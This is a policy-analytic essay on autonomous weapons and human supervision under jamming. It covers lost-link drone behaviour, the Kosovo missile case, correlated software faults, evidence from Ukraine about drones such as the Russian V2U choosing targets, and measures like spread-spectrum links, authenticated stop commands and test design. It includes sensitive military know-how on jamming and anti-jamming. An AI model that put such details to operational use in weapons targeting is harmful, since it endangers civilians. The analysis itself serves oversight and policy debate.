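A drone diving at a truck its operator chose can lose its link and still finish the attack, because its software keeps the truck in view. But children may have reached the truck since the operator last saw it, and the law sometimes requires an attacker to cancel an attack.

The older the operator's last view of the target, the more the scene may have changed by impact. If the link fails at the start of the final run, a person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers about 17 metres before impact. If it fails 10 km out, the flight takes four minutes and the same person covers more than 330 metres. The view of the road on which the operator based the approval is still nearly current in the first case but close to worthless in the second. Bystanders also arrive much sooner near a truck on a village street than near a bomber parked on a military airfield.

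There is a reasonable case for letting the weapon finish its attack. Armies already accept that they can't recall an artillery shell after firing it. Breaking off the attack also sends the warhead somewhere else, possibly somewhere worse. And if weapons always abort when they lose contact, the enemy can stop them with any jammer that cuts the link.

The comparison with a shell fails when the person who launched the weapon was relying on being able to check the target again before impact. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes such a case from the Kosovo war. On 17 April 1999, the crew of an American F-15E fired a missile at coordinates where headquarters believed there was a Serbian radar. The weapons officer guided the missile remotely, using a camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple.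 Three seconds before impact, the officer steered the missile into an empty field. The recording later showed a church and no identifiable radar.

In those 12 seconds, the crew learned what was already on the ground. If the link had failed and the missile had held its course, it would probably have hit the church, even though humans had chosen the target. One anecdote cannot establish how often a late veto saves lives, but it shows that some approvals are provisional. A designer could allow for this by letting a weapon that loses contact finish its attack only if the operator has positively confirmed the target and the link fails within the last few seconds.

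### Where limits hold and where they fail

Limits on area, duration and target type matter most when nobody can intervene. According to the ICRC's 2019 report, such constraints make a weapon's effects more predictable, but only "to some extent". Scharre illustrates their effect by comparing two weapons that home in on radar. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes and can engage only a radar close to where its crew aimed it. The Harpy searches for more than 30 times as long over a wide area. If the same fault made both weapons misidentify friendly radars as enemy ones, the Harpy would be much more likely to find a friendly radar.

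Even so, a Harpy can hit only one wrong target, because it destroys itself in the attack. Scharre contrasts it with a hypothetical reusable drone that carries several missiles, stays airborne for 8 to 24 hours and could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. The number of warheads therefore limits how many attacks a weapon can make, and jamming cannot change that limit.

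A time limit also restricts distance, even if the weapon cannot determine its position. At 150 km/h, a munition that shuts down after 20 minutes cannot get more than 50 km from its launch point without a tailwind. A time limit does little to contain long-range weapons. Some Ukrainian drones were flying to targets up to 1,000 km from Ukraine, and a timer long enough to let one reach Ust-Luga in Russia would also let it reach Auvere in Estonia.

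Even when the weapon knows its true position, a boundary on the map may fail to stop it because of the boundary's settings. PX4 lets the user choose what happens when a vehicle crosses the boundary. One option is to send a warning, which is useless if the operator is out of contact. Another is to shut the vehicle down in flight, but PX4 disables this by default because it is dangerous. Both settings are sensible on a civilian drone, but a weapons maker who borrowed the software would have to change them deliberately.

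Limits on target type restrict what a weapon aims at, but not what it hits when it falls, as the chimney at Auvere shows. They also don't account for a target's surroundings, so a weapon limited to radars can attack one beside a hospital as well as one on an empty hill. Scharre observes that someone firing a HARM can consider whether the particular radar is near civilians, while someone launching a Harpy can judge only whether attacking radars across the whole area is acceptable.

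### One fault in many weapons

Human operators rarely all make the same mistake at the same moment, but Scharre argues that a flaw in one weapon probably exists in every weapon that runs the same program. A military planner therefore has to consider the damage that all weapons of one type could do together. Scharre gives the example of eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific, whose onboard computers shut down when the planes crossed the international date line because of a flaw that testing had not caught.

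Even if the software is reliable on average, drones that share a flaw can all fail at once. To take invented numbers, suppose that 200 drones lose contact each day, and each has a 1 per cent chance of attacking something it should not. If the faults are independent, about two drones go wrong each day, and the chance that more than ten do is below 1 in 100,000. If all 200 instead share one flaw, which some condition triggers on one day in a hundred, the average is still two per day, but all 200 attack the wrong thing on the same day.

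Jamming makes the second pattern more likely, because it can trigger the lost-link routines of many weapons at once. It also cuts off the people who might contain the damage. Scharre credits human operators with preventing more friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003 by halting the Patriot batteries after the first two. A crew that sees one Harpy go wrong can refuse to launch more, but it may have no way to recall those already in the air.

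Scharre reasoned in 2016 from accidents in aviation, nuclear power and stock trading, and had no case of an autonomous fleet turning on its own side. Shared software has become common since. 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* notes that Spider Web was not the first Ukrainian attack to use ArduPilot. But a common program does not guarantee a common failure, because each user chooses the timeouts and responses. One unit's drones may circle when they lose contact, while another's, running the same autopilot, carry on to the target. An army that copies one settings file to every drone loses the protection this variation provides.

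## Has jamming in Ukraine led to more autonomous weapons?

Many accounts of the war in Ukraine hold that jamming forces armies to build autonomous weapons. Qubit's *Autonóm fegyverek a jövő hadseregében*, a Hungarian article from May 2026, argues that autonomous weapons are a military necessity because a machine must be able to decide alone when its connection breaks. The headline of Valle (2026), *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* ("Jamming is forcing AI drones into being in Ukraine"), makes a similar claim, but the article reports that people still fly the drones by hand and that software only recognises objects and steers the last stretch of the flight.

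The strong claim that jamming has led to more autonomous weapons is true only if jamming stops many drones, armies respond by moving work from the operator to onboard software, and that work includes choosing the target. A drone that steers itself to a target chosen by an operator is not an autonomous weapon. Good evidence shows that jamming stops many drones and has led armies to use more onboard guidance. The evidence that software now chooses targets comes mainly from the wreckage of a few Russian drones. Armies also have several reasons other than jamming to want weapons that choose their own targets.

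### How many drones does jamming stop?

The most quoted figure, that Ukraine loses about 10,000 drones a month, comes from a May 2023 report by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. In the passage, which UAS Vision reproduces, the figure follows a description of at least one major Russian electronic warfare system for every 10 km of front. RUSI attributed the figures to three unnamed Ukrainian officers. The 10,000 covers all losses, and the passage does not give a separate number for drones lost to jamming.

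That August, Yuri Shchyhol, who headed Ukraine's state communications service, gave a far lower figure of 40 to 45 reconnaissance drones lost a day, or roughly 1,300 a month. RUSI's *Russia and Ukraine are filling the sky with drones* (2023) leaves open whether the think tank had overstated the losses or officials were playing them down. Some of the gap may arise because Shchyhol's figure covered only reconnaissance drones. Three years later, Qubit still presented the 10,000 figure as current and attributed most of the losses to jamming.

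Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army Research Centre based on 38 interviews, puts Ukraine's drone use at more than 200,000 a month in 2025, up from about 10,000 a month in 2024. The 2024 figure looks much too low. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024, or more than 160,000 a month. Molloy's figures also include attack drones that hit their targets, so they don't measure losses to jamming.

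Hit rates come closer to measuring how much a broken link reduces a drone's effectiveness. Bondar reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that successfully engage their targets from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent, so a unit often needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These numbers come from interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have products to sell, and a strike counts as successful if it lands within a "reasonable radius" of the target. The study calls the improvement three- to fourfold, although its ranges imply anything from 3.5 to 8 times. Bondar also attributes part of the improvement to autonomy making up for unskilled pilots, so jamming cannot account for all of it.

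Other defences also stop many drones. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports on a newer RUSI study in which Ukrainian officers said that only about a tenth of long-range drones reach well-defended targets. Molloy reports that Ukraine intercepted 92 per cent of Russia's Shahed-type drones in May 2026. Software that lets a drone fly without a link does not protect it from missiles or interceptors.

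### Fibre-optic control

One way to avoid jamming is to replace the radio link with a cable. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a glass fibre behind it that carries video to the operator and commands to the drone. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as Flash, documented Russian drones of this kind on 7 March 2024, and according to Molloy, Ukraine had copied them within a week. One Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that his company had built one in 2022, but that 500 metres of cable cost $1,000 at the time. By January 2026 the typical range was 15 to 25 km. Reports since then describe ranges of 40 to 50 km, and up to 65 km for some Russian drones.

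Fibre-optic control does not transfer any decisions from the human to the machine. The operator of the drone diving at the truck would still see the video and be able to call off the strike, probably more reliably than over any radio link. The cable also works in basements and stairwells, where a radio-controlled drone loses its signal.

A fibre-optic drone's spool leaves less weight for explosives, and the fibre snags. In the woods of Russia's Kursk region, Russian drones had to fly so slowly that Ukrainian soldiers shot them down with shotguns. The fibre also leads back to whoever launched the drone. Qubit reports that Ukrainian units have followed cables to Russian drone bases and destroyed them with rockets, and calls the technology a dead end that never spread widely in Ukraine.

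That last judgement doesn't fit what other researchers found. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes both armies having trouble with image-recognition software in 2024 and early 2025 and turning to fibre-optic drones instead. A Ukrainian company commander said his side was concentrating on fibre. In those months, jamming pushed both armies towards a weapon that kept a human in control until the end. Crews also found ways to keep their radio links working. In 2023 most drones used two bands, at 868 and 915 MHz. Molloy's interviewees describe a spread from about 300 to 1,200 MHz, along with frequency-hopping digital video and, on some drones, SIM cards for Ukrainian mobile networks.

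### Terminal guidance

The case that jamming led to more autonomy is strongest for terminal guidance. The Institute for the Study of War reports that drones were losing their operators' signal before reaching their targets, so Ukraine began developing drones that could store an image of a target and track it. The operator finds and marks the target, and the software then corrects the flight until impact.

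24 Kanal's *украинские дроны вышли на новый уровень работы*, which draws on a Business Insider report, describes two current examples. The Hornet, made by Perennial Autonomy, connects to its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal. According to Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former operator who is now an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, the signal can drop when the drone turns sharply or dives steeply. The drone then uses its target lock to complete the attack. The TFL-1, from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, is a module that crews can fit to many types of drone.

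Here the machine takes over the steering. If the link is lost, the operator can no longer call off the strike either.

That gap can last longer as the software improves. According to Bondar's study, the range at which drones recognise targets has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat, and to 2 km in good conditions. A drone flying at 150 km/h would reach its target 7 seconds after locking on at 300 metres, or 24 seconds after locking on at 1 km.

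Not everyone in the industry accepts these ranges. A Ukrainian manufacturer told an interviewer in May 2025 that the technology was still "raw" and that the cameras on small drones could not recognise a target at 500 metres. Footage from January 2024 shows a Russian Lancet-3 locking on to an armoured vehicle, then swerving at the last moment into a pile of debris.

Terminal guidance also helps only if the operator still has video when the target comes into view. The head of one Ukrainian drone company complained in 2024 that Russia placed its jammers along the front line rather than beside the targets, so drones lost contact soon after launch. When a drone is cut off that early, the operator has not yet marked a target for it to track. The drone needs a cable, a better radio or software that can search for a target by itself, and only the search software would make it an autonomous weapon.

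It is unclear whether the Hornet already has such software. Zhluktenko says the operator makes the final choice of target. But *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) quotes Nick Brown of the defence analysis firm Janes, who says Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards "a rough target area over 100 miles away" and use AI to direct the drones onto Russian military targets as they find them. Both accounts could be right if crews use the drone in more than one way. If Brown's description is accurate and nobody approves the individual targets, those Hornets are autonomous weapons.

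Most drones in the war in Ukraine had no AI guidance when Bondar counted them. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of that year's production. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance, which would mean about a million drones if it met that goal.

### The satellite link as a weak point

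The Hornet uses Starlink, and that link can fail without jamming. Molloy lists satellite terminals, ground control stations and relays among the equipment that each side hunts first. Restrictions on the service can also break the link, as the Starshield speed limit of October and November 2026 did for fast drones.

A speed limit is a particular problem for a drone that dives, because it speeds up just when the operator most needs the video. Terminal guidance would let the drone finish its attack even if the operator lost the video. Ukraine therefore has a reason to want onboard guidance apart from Russian jamming, although there is no public evidence that the restrictions changed any drone's design.

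### Finding the way without satellites

Jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation have encouraged another kind of onboard software, which works out a drone's position by matching its camera's view of the ground to stored images. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, a Ukrainian article from September 2026, names electronic warfare as one of the main drivers of autonomy. Iryna Terekh, who runs the weapons maker Fire Point, told UNN that the company uses map comparison to make the final correction to a drone's course. She also said that a human should still make the final decision.

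Map-matching calculates position with a camera and a processor instead of a satellite receiver. It does not decide whom to attack. The technique predates the war. AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a November 2026 investigation into Russian long-range weapons, notes that American Tomahawk cruise missiles used a version of it in the 1980s. Small, cheap drones can now carry it too.

The drones that lost signal during Spider Web, the June 2025 attack on Russian bomber bases, apparently had similarly modest autonomy and followed pre-planned routes to assigned targets. Russia still seems to have taken the possibility of image recognition seriously. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War says that aircraft later appeared with different paint and with tyres laid on them, to confuse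 software designed to recognise normal-looking planes.

### Russia's V2U

The V2U, a small Russian attack drone, appears to choose its own targets. In June 2025, Ukraine's Defence Intelligence said the drone's key feature was its ability to search for and select targets using AI (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). It carried a Chinese minicomputer built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin module and had only one GPS receiver. A person could still take over at that stage, using a manual mode that UNITED24 Media says connected through a Ukrainian mobile operator's SIM card.

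Beskrestnov said in September 2025 that he had just examined his third captured V2U without a modem, and concluded that the drone now had no communication channel at all. Телеграф's *Угроза будущего* (2026) ("Threat of the Future") quotes him warning that it could patrol a road or railway by itself, looking for something to attack, and saying that such drones had already struck crowds at markets. If he is right about the hardware, people decide where to send the drone and what its software can recognise, but they cannot choose or veto the object it hits.

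In mid-2025, the Institute for the Study of War described what is probably the same drone, flying in groups of two to six with coloured wings so they could recognise each other. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day in tests, and no operator had to approve their strikes.

In a more recent case, on 6 July 2026, a small winged Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia crashed into a wall and killed three civilians, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which relays a New York Times investigation. Ukrainian investigators believe that people sent the drone to the area and that its software then chose the target. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* adds that they found Nvidia minicomputers but no antennas in wreckage from this and other strikes. The target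 was most likely the station's propane tanks. The software was unencrypted, and *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that its object-recognition code was still readable.

This evidence all comes from Ukraine, which is at war with the drone's maker. But missing antennas are fairly easy to check, and readable code is better evidence than a manufacturer's brochure. The claim about the propane tanks is an inference from what the software had learned to recognise. The wreckage is much stronger evidence that nobody was steering the drone at the end than it is for any explanation of why the drone flew where it did.

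### Has anyone fielded full autonomy?

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (July 2026), by Bondar and Matt Mande, says that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy" ("edge" means on the drone itself), and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. But it also calls the V2U fully autonomous, and later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Another 2026 CSIS study, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, says that Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat".

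Much of the contradiction comes from differing definitions of autonomy. Bondar and Mande's end-to-end autonomy means giving a machine a goal and leaving it to plan its route, navigate without GPS, find and identify the target, and choose how to strike. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon requires only that it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A V2U that flies to a set area and attacks whatever best matches its stored images could meet the Pentagon's definition but fall well short of Bondar and Mande's. The paper's remark about Russia fielding fully autonomous systems is harder to reconcile with its own definition.

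The same difference explains why Euromaidan Press reported in April 2026, after more than a dozen interviews, that fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet. Its sources meant a reliable machine that could replace a skilled pilot. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces told the outlet that AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots spotted, even though developers had trained the software on plenty of footage of Russian tanks. An expert interviewed by UNN warned that an error during a 200 km flight without an operator could make a drone a threat to friendly troops or civilians.

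Evidence published since July strengthens the case that Russia is using weapons that choose their own targets, but not the case that these weapons work well. The Zaporizhzhia findings appeared in August. In November, AIN published an investigation reporting that Russia uses drones and missiles that keep homing after losing contact. AIN wrote that Ukrainian intelligence also reports drones and cruise missiles that can search for and choose targets. Bondar said in a webinar, Defense Daily reported, that technology for drones with little or no human intervention had not yet lived up to its promise, and described AI as part of the continuing race over radio communications.

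### Other reasons for autonomy

Bondar's remark supports the common claim, but officials and manufacturers she interviewed in Ukraine repeatedly told her that the central aim of autonomy was to take soldiers out of direct combat, because Russia has far more people. A single drone strike still takes three to six people, by Bondar and Mande's count: a pilot for each drone, someone watching the sensors, an engineer for the payload and a commander. A developer who goes by "Walrus" told Euromaidan Press that with autonomous weapons, one operator could control strikes on several targets at once. Bondar reports that autonomy software also shortens training to between 30 minutes and a day.

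Distance also breaks links, because hills and the curve of the Earth block radio signals even when nobody is jamming them. In May 2025 Ukraine announced a "mother drone" that could carry two smaller attack drones up to 300 km and find and strike targets autonomously. The Institute for the Study of War considered it unclear how autonomous the system really was. At such ranges a satellite link might keep a person involved, but a drone that doesn't need the link is cheaper to operate and harder to disrupt.

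Operating weapons from a long distance does not always lead to autonomy. In March 2026 Ukrainian crews used remotely operated interceptors to destroy Shahed drones, and the defence minister said the following month that operators could work from hundreds or even thousands of kilometres away. Remote operation moved people out of danger and left them in control, but it made them more dependent on the connection.

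The wish to protect operators is partly a response to attacks on oversight infrastructure. Russia's Rubicon unit hunts drone crews, and Euromaidan Press lists being able to launch from farther away as one of the attractions of autonomy. Attacks on the people who supervise a weapon may therefore lead to autonomy even where jamming does not. This makes the broader claim, that attacks on supervision encourage armies to do without it, better supported than the narrow claim about jamming.

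Fibre-optic drones offer a rough way to separate these causes. Jamming does not affect them, so an army whose only problem was jamming would have much less need for autonomous weapons within the cable's range. Ukrainian developers still want autonomous weapons because every fibre-optic drone needs a pilot. In April 2026, Kyrylo Budanov, Ukraine's former military intelligence chief, argued for drones that identify targets independently. UNITED24 Media reports him as saying that adding more drones no longer shifted the balance and that both sides had nearly reached the limits of existing control technologies.

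Russia's motive for making the V2U autonomous is mostly guesswork. Beskrestnov points out that a drone with no link leaves nothing to jam, and Ukrainian intelligence takes the single GPS receiver as a sign that Russia expected satellite navigation to fail. Both explanations fit the hardware, but Russia may also have removed the modem because it relied on Ukrainian mobile networks, which Ukraine could shut off, or to save money and weight. No published Russian document explains the choice. Jamming clearly gave both armies a reason to let software finish a strike that a person had begun. The shortage of soldiers and the distances involved were probably as important as jamming in leading them to let software choose the target.

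## Can supervision be made to survive attack?

Armies can respond to jamming without letting software choose targets. They can harden the link between operator and weapon, design weapons that rely on it less, or put the operator close enough for a weak link to work. Each option has drawbacks, and none stops every attack.

### Hardening the link

In the earlier jamming example, the operator was 20 km from the drone and the jammer 2 km from it, so the jamming reached the drone 100 times (20 dB) stronger than the operator's signal. A directional antenna on the drone can make up that difference if it receives signals 100 times more strongly from the operator's direction than from the jammer's. This works well when the drone is flying towards a jammer near the target, because the jammer is then in front of the drone and the operator behind it. It fails if the jammer lies in the same direction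 as the operator. Janes (2021) notes that radios transmitting in all directions are easier to detect and disrupt, and describes a directional system for small drones that Collins Aerospace developed with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency.

Spread-spectrum radios send a message across a much wider band of frequencies than it needs, in a pattern that the receiver knows. The receiver reverses the pattern, which gathers the message together again and leaves the jamming scattered. The advantage is roughly:

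gain = width of the band ÷ data rate

Spreading a message sent at 50 kilobits a second across 50 MHz strengthens it 1,000-fold relative to the jamming. If the jamming arrives 100 times stronger than the signal, the signal ends up ten times stronger than the jamming, and the drone can probably read the message. A kilometre from the jammer, where the jamming arrives 441 times stronger, the signal ends up only about twice as strong, and reception is doubtful. Video at 5 megabits a second gains only tenfold in the same band, so the jamming still drowns it out. The same radio can therefore carry orders and a few still pictures through jamming that blocks video.

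Many spread-spectrum radios hop rapidly between frequencies, but a guest article in Military Embedded Systems reports that newer jammers use software to track and suppress control links. The article adds that many cheap drones still carry basic commercial radios, and that their operators accept losing more links. Low power and short bursts help to hide a transmission, according to the Hoover Institution, though a weak signal is easier to jam once the enemy finds it.

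Relays shorten the distance the signal has to travel. With a relay drone 5 km from the weapon, the jamming in the example is about 6 times stronger than the orders instead of 100 times. A relay can also carry the signal over a hill. Optical links use a laser beam, which a radio jammer cannot affect, and fibre-optic drones get the same protection from a cable. In the research call *Air Vehicle Communication in a Denied Environment*, the US Navy's SBIR program asked companies to design a small encrypted link that could use radio, laser or both.

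| Measure | Main cost | Attack it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Directional antenna | Accurate aiming from a moving aircraft | A jammer in line with the operator |
| Spread-spectrum signal | A wide band of frequencies and less room for video | A jammer powerful or close enough to overcome the gain |
| Relay network | More aircraft or masts, and some added delay | Shooting down the relays |
| Optical link | Precise aiming and clear air | Smoke, or a strike on either end |
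| Backup route | Extra weight, equipment and training | A strike on anything the routes share |

An enemy who feeds the drone a false position or breaks into the control station gets around all five measures.

### Backups that fail together

Suppose a drone has two channels, and each fails on 10 per cent of missions. If the failures are independent, both channels fail on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of missions. Now suppose that both channels also pass through one satellite, which fails 5 per cent of the time:

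chance of losing both = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595, or about 6 per cent

A third channel through the same satellite reduces this to 5.1 per cent, but adding more channels cannot bring it below 5 per cent. A shared power source limits the benefit of extra channels in the same way.

Shared parts are easy to overlook. Two radios from different manufacturers may run off one generator, and a satellite route and a mobile-phone route may end at the same login server. The speed limit that affected Ukrainian drones in autumn 2026 would have applied to both terminals if a drone had carried two for the same SpaceX satellite service. The calculation also assumes that failures are accidental. An enemy who knows about the shared satellite will attack it first, so the risk in wartime could be much higher than 5 per cent.

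Distributing a system reduces this risk but makes the system harder to control. Andreas Hellander, whose company Scaleout sells distributed AI systems, says in TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity* that centralisation gives commanders a clear place to enforce their policies but concentrates risk. In Scaleout's design, a unit that loses contact keeps running its last approved AI model. This keeps the software working but doesn't help a person overrule it.

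### Needing less of the link

DARPA's CODE programme (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment) tried to make groups of drones useful with very little communication. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA launches CODE program for UAVs to share information and work together* (2014) reported that DARPA planned to spend about $54 million on contracts in three phases. One aim was to keep commanders informed and in control despite jamming.

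DARPA's *CODE Takes Next Steps toward More Sophisticated, Resilient, and Collaborative Unmanned Air* (2016) describes how the control station would work. A commander circles some drones on a screen, says "This is Group 1", circles part of the map and tells the group to search it. The software divides up the search and hands the group's previous tasks to other drones. Depending on rules set before the mission, it then either waits for approval, which keeps the commander in the loop, or carries out the new plan at once, which puts the commander on the loop.

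The designers could rely on a link of no more than 50 kilobits a second back to the commander. Atherton, in *To understand autonomous weapons, think about electronic warfare*, quotes Scharre's estimate that such a link might carry a low-resolution snapshot every other second. Each picture could be at most 12.5 kilobytes, while an ordinary phone photograph is a few megabytes. A drone at 150 km/h flies 83 metres between pictures, so its operator would get about six during the final 500 metres. If six drones shared the link equally, the operator would get about one from each over that distance.

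Suppose each picture is 320 pixels wide and shows 100 metres of road. A 7-metre truck is then about 22 pixels long, and a child standing beside it is about one pixel wide. The operator can probably tell the truck from a building and see whether it is in a village or an open field. Such a picture might well have revealed the church steeple in the Kosovo case, because a steeple is large and does not move. But the operator cannot reliably see the child, or tell whether someone is raising their hands or lifting a weapon. Zooming in would show the person more clearly but cut out the surroundings.

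The software also influences what the commander sees, because it has to pick which objects to photograph. A commander can reject a school bus that the software has labelled a tank, but may never learn about a crowd that the software did not flag.

DARPA tested CODE at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (DARPA, 2018) describes a three-week test series in which a human commander gave objectives to up to six real drones and 24 virtual ones. Without communications or GPS, the drones searched for and engaged both planned targets and new ones that appeared during the mission. A simulated air-defence system protected the targets. In the final demonstration in February 2019, six real RQ-23 Tigershark drones and up to 14 virtual ones flew four runs. DARPA (2019) says they achieved their objectives even without communications or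 GPS. Previously, a drone that lost contact would have returned to its last programmed mission.

The trials were easier than combat because the targets and threats were virtual and the Tigersharks had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft that DARPA meant to equip. DARPA's announcements do not include the rate of mistaken engagements or how often a commander spotted a bad target in time. The trials are good evidence that a mission can continue without a link, but not that supervision can, because when the link was down the drones engaged new targets with no human directing them.

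The US Army still wants weapons that need less communication. Breaking Defense (2022) quotes Army official Ted Maciuba telling an audience in Paris, "The more autonomy you have, the less communications you need." Defense One's *The Army wants drones that understand ‘commander’s intent’* (2025) reports that the Army was looking for software that would let people give drones orders instead of flying them.

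A weapon can need less capacity on its communications link and still wait for human approval before firing. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes an October 2026 DARPA test at Fort Knox, Kentucky, in which four robotic ground vehicles moved and detected targets by themselves, but a human had to approve each simulated shot. This saves the capacity that remote driving would use. The approval still has to reach the vehicle over the link, and the article does not mention any jamming.

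### Moving the operator closer

If the operator moves from 20 km to 4 km from the drone, the jamming that reaches the drone is 4 times as strong as the operator's signal instead of 100 times. A shorter link also crosses fewer hills, and an operator in an aircraft can see over them. The operator could ride in an armoured vehicle behind a group of robots, or in an aircraft accompanying drones.

Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026) describes a US Army Research Laboratory study of such an arrangement. In a two-week simulation, 13 soldiers operated a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, an aircraft and shared drones against an enemy force controlled by other people. The soldiers adapted quickly, and their reported workload stayed stable as missions became more complex. The study suggests that soldiers can manage the work, but a simulation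 cannot show how well they would supervise weapons while under fire.

In Ukraine, an operator 4 km from a target near the front would be in severe danger. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), Michael Carey's essay for the Lieber Institute, quotes the commander of Ukraine's drone forces describing a zone about 25 km deep on each side of the front where drones make movement close to suicidal. Evacuating a wounded soldier takes 24 to 72 hours, according to The Cipher Brief, and Ukraine's defence minister wants to take drone operators off the battlefield altogether.

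Even so, remote control has sometimes worked at the front. The Cipher Brief also reports that in late 2025, Ukrainian ground robots held front-line positions for 45 days while operators controlled them from safe locations, although soldiers reloaded the robots every 48 hours. Moving operators forward makes most sense where the enemy has strong jammers but few ways to hit a vehicle or aircraft. Russia has plenty of jammers and attack drones in Ukraine.

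### Stop and recall commands

An operator who cannot watch or steer a weapon may still be able to stop it. A stop command tells the weapon to abandon its attack, and a recall command tells it to come back. The weapon must be able to check that either command is genuine. In one common method, the weapon and the control station share a secret key. The station uses the key to calculate a short code from the command and a counter that never repeats, and sends the code with the command. The weapon repeats the calculation and obeys only if the codes match. An enemy without the key cannot forge a command, and the counter lets the weapon reject a genuine command that the enemy has recorded and replayed.

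Stop commands can be very short. A 256-bit message at 200 bits a second takes 1.3 seconds to send. Spreading it across 50 MHz gives a processing gain of 250,000, so in principle it could get through jamming 10,000 times stronger than the signal, though jamming that strong may overload the receiver's electronics. Even a clear stop channel is of limited use if the operator's screen is blank, because the operator doesn't know whether there is anything to stop.

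The stop channel is also a target. An enemy who wants the attack to go wrong can jam the channel, and an enemy who steals the key can call off the attack. An enemy has the most to gain if one order stops every weapon, but such an order is also the best remedy when a software fault affects the whole fleet. Giving each weapon its own key limits the damage from a theft, but the operator may then have to send 200 separate orders, which takes more than four minutes at 1.3 seconds each on one channel.

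Designers can instead make the weapon wait for permission. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli proposes a check outside the AI system, so that an enemy who has deceived the AI cannot influence the check. The weapon would pause before a high-stakes action and abort if authorisation did not arrive within a limited time. It could gather sensor data or change position without permission, but would need a human's explicit approval to strike near protected civilian infrastructure.

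If a weapon will attack unless an operator sends a stop command, jamming lets the attack continue. Requiring the operator's permission means that jamming prevents the attack, which protects civilians but gives the enemy an easy defence. The pause for permission also has to come early enough, since a munition circling at a safe height can wait 30 seconds for an answer but a drone already in its dive cannot.

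### What a jamming test would measure

A test of supervision has to measure more than whether the weapon reaches its target. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a US congressional commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She questioned whether someone supervising several AI systems could recognise a bad recommendation and intervene in time.

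Testers could answer that by placing wrong targets and simulated civilians in the weapon's path, then jamming the link without warning the operator. They would record:

- how many of the wrong targets the operator noticed;
- how long each stop order took to change what the weapon did, and how many arrived too late;
- how long the operator and the weapon each took to realise that the link had failed or that the position was false;
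- where each weapon ended up after losing contact.

Testers would repeat the test with the jammer in different places and at different strengths, then disable parts that the backup routes share. The people playing the enemy should be free to change tactics. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026) notes that Pentagon policy already requires proof that an autonomous weapon works against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The Atlantic Council also wants testers to expose military AI to battlefield conditions that were absent from its training.

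To show with 95 per cent confidence that stop orders fail less than 5 per cent of the time, testers need 59 independent trials without a failure, or 299 to show a failure rate below 1 per cent. CODE's final demonstration had four runs. If each run counts as one trial, a system that failed half the time would still have a 1 in 16 chance of completing all four. Virtual targets make large numbers of trials affordable, but only flights against real jammers can show whether the simulated radio link behaves like a real one.

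### Must a weapon keep its tether?

Deveraux, writing for the US Army War College, thinks the debate focuses too much on the last moments of a strike. In Deveraux's view, humans always control autonomous weapons because people design them, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. Deveraux therefore wants the Pentagon to say clearly what people must do before launch.

Certification would require the operators and planners of autonomous weapons to complete special training, including simulated missions. Rules on authority could let commanders at different levels approve different weapons, so a division might control those that fly deep into enemy territory while a brigade or battalion controls less controversial ones. Restrictions would include a planning checklist covering the flight path, the engagement area and how long the weapon may operate without human contact. Accountability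 would require units to report and investigate unintended engagements. Deveraux argues that if a trained staff has planned a lawful attack in this way, humans have exercised enough judgement to launch it.

The time limit on operating without contact is especially useful, because it makes a commander decide in advance how old the last human look at the target may get. A few minutes may be reasonable for a warship on an empty sea but far too long for a truck in a village. The Kosovo case shows the weakness of relying on planning alone, because only the missile's live pictures revealed the church.

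Carey also wants commanders to make the main decisions before launch. They would divide the battlefield into areas by risk and give the weapon a map showing how much autonomy it may use in each area, and for how long. When that permission expires, the weapon would switch to its most restrictive mode. Carey concedes that keeping the map correct as the battle moves is the hard part. Jamming makes it harder, because a commander who learns that refugees have entered a low-risk area cannot send the weapon a new map.

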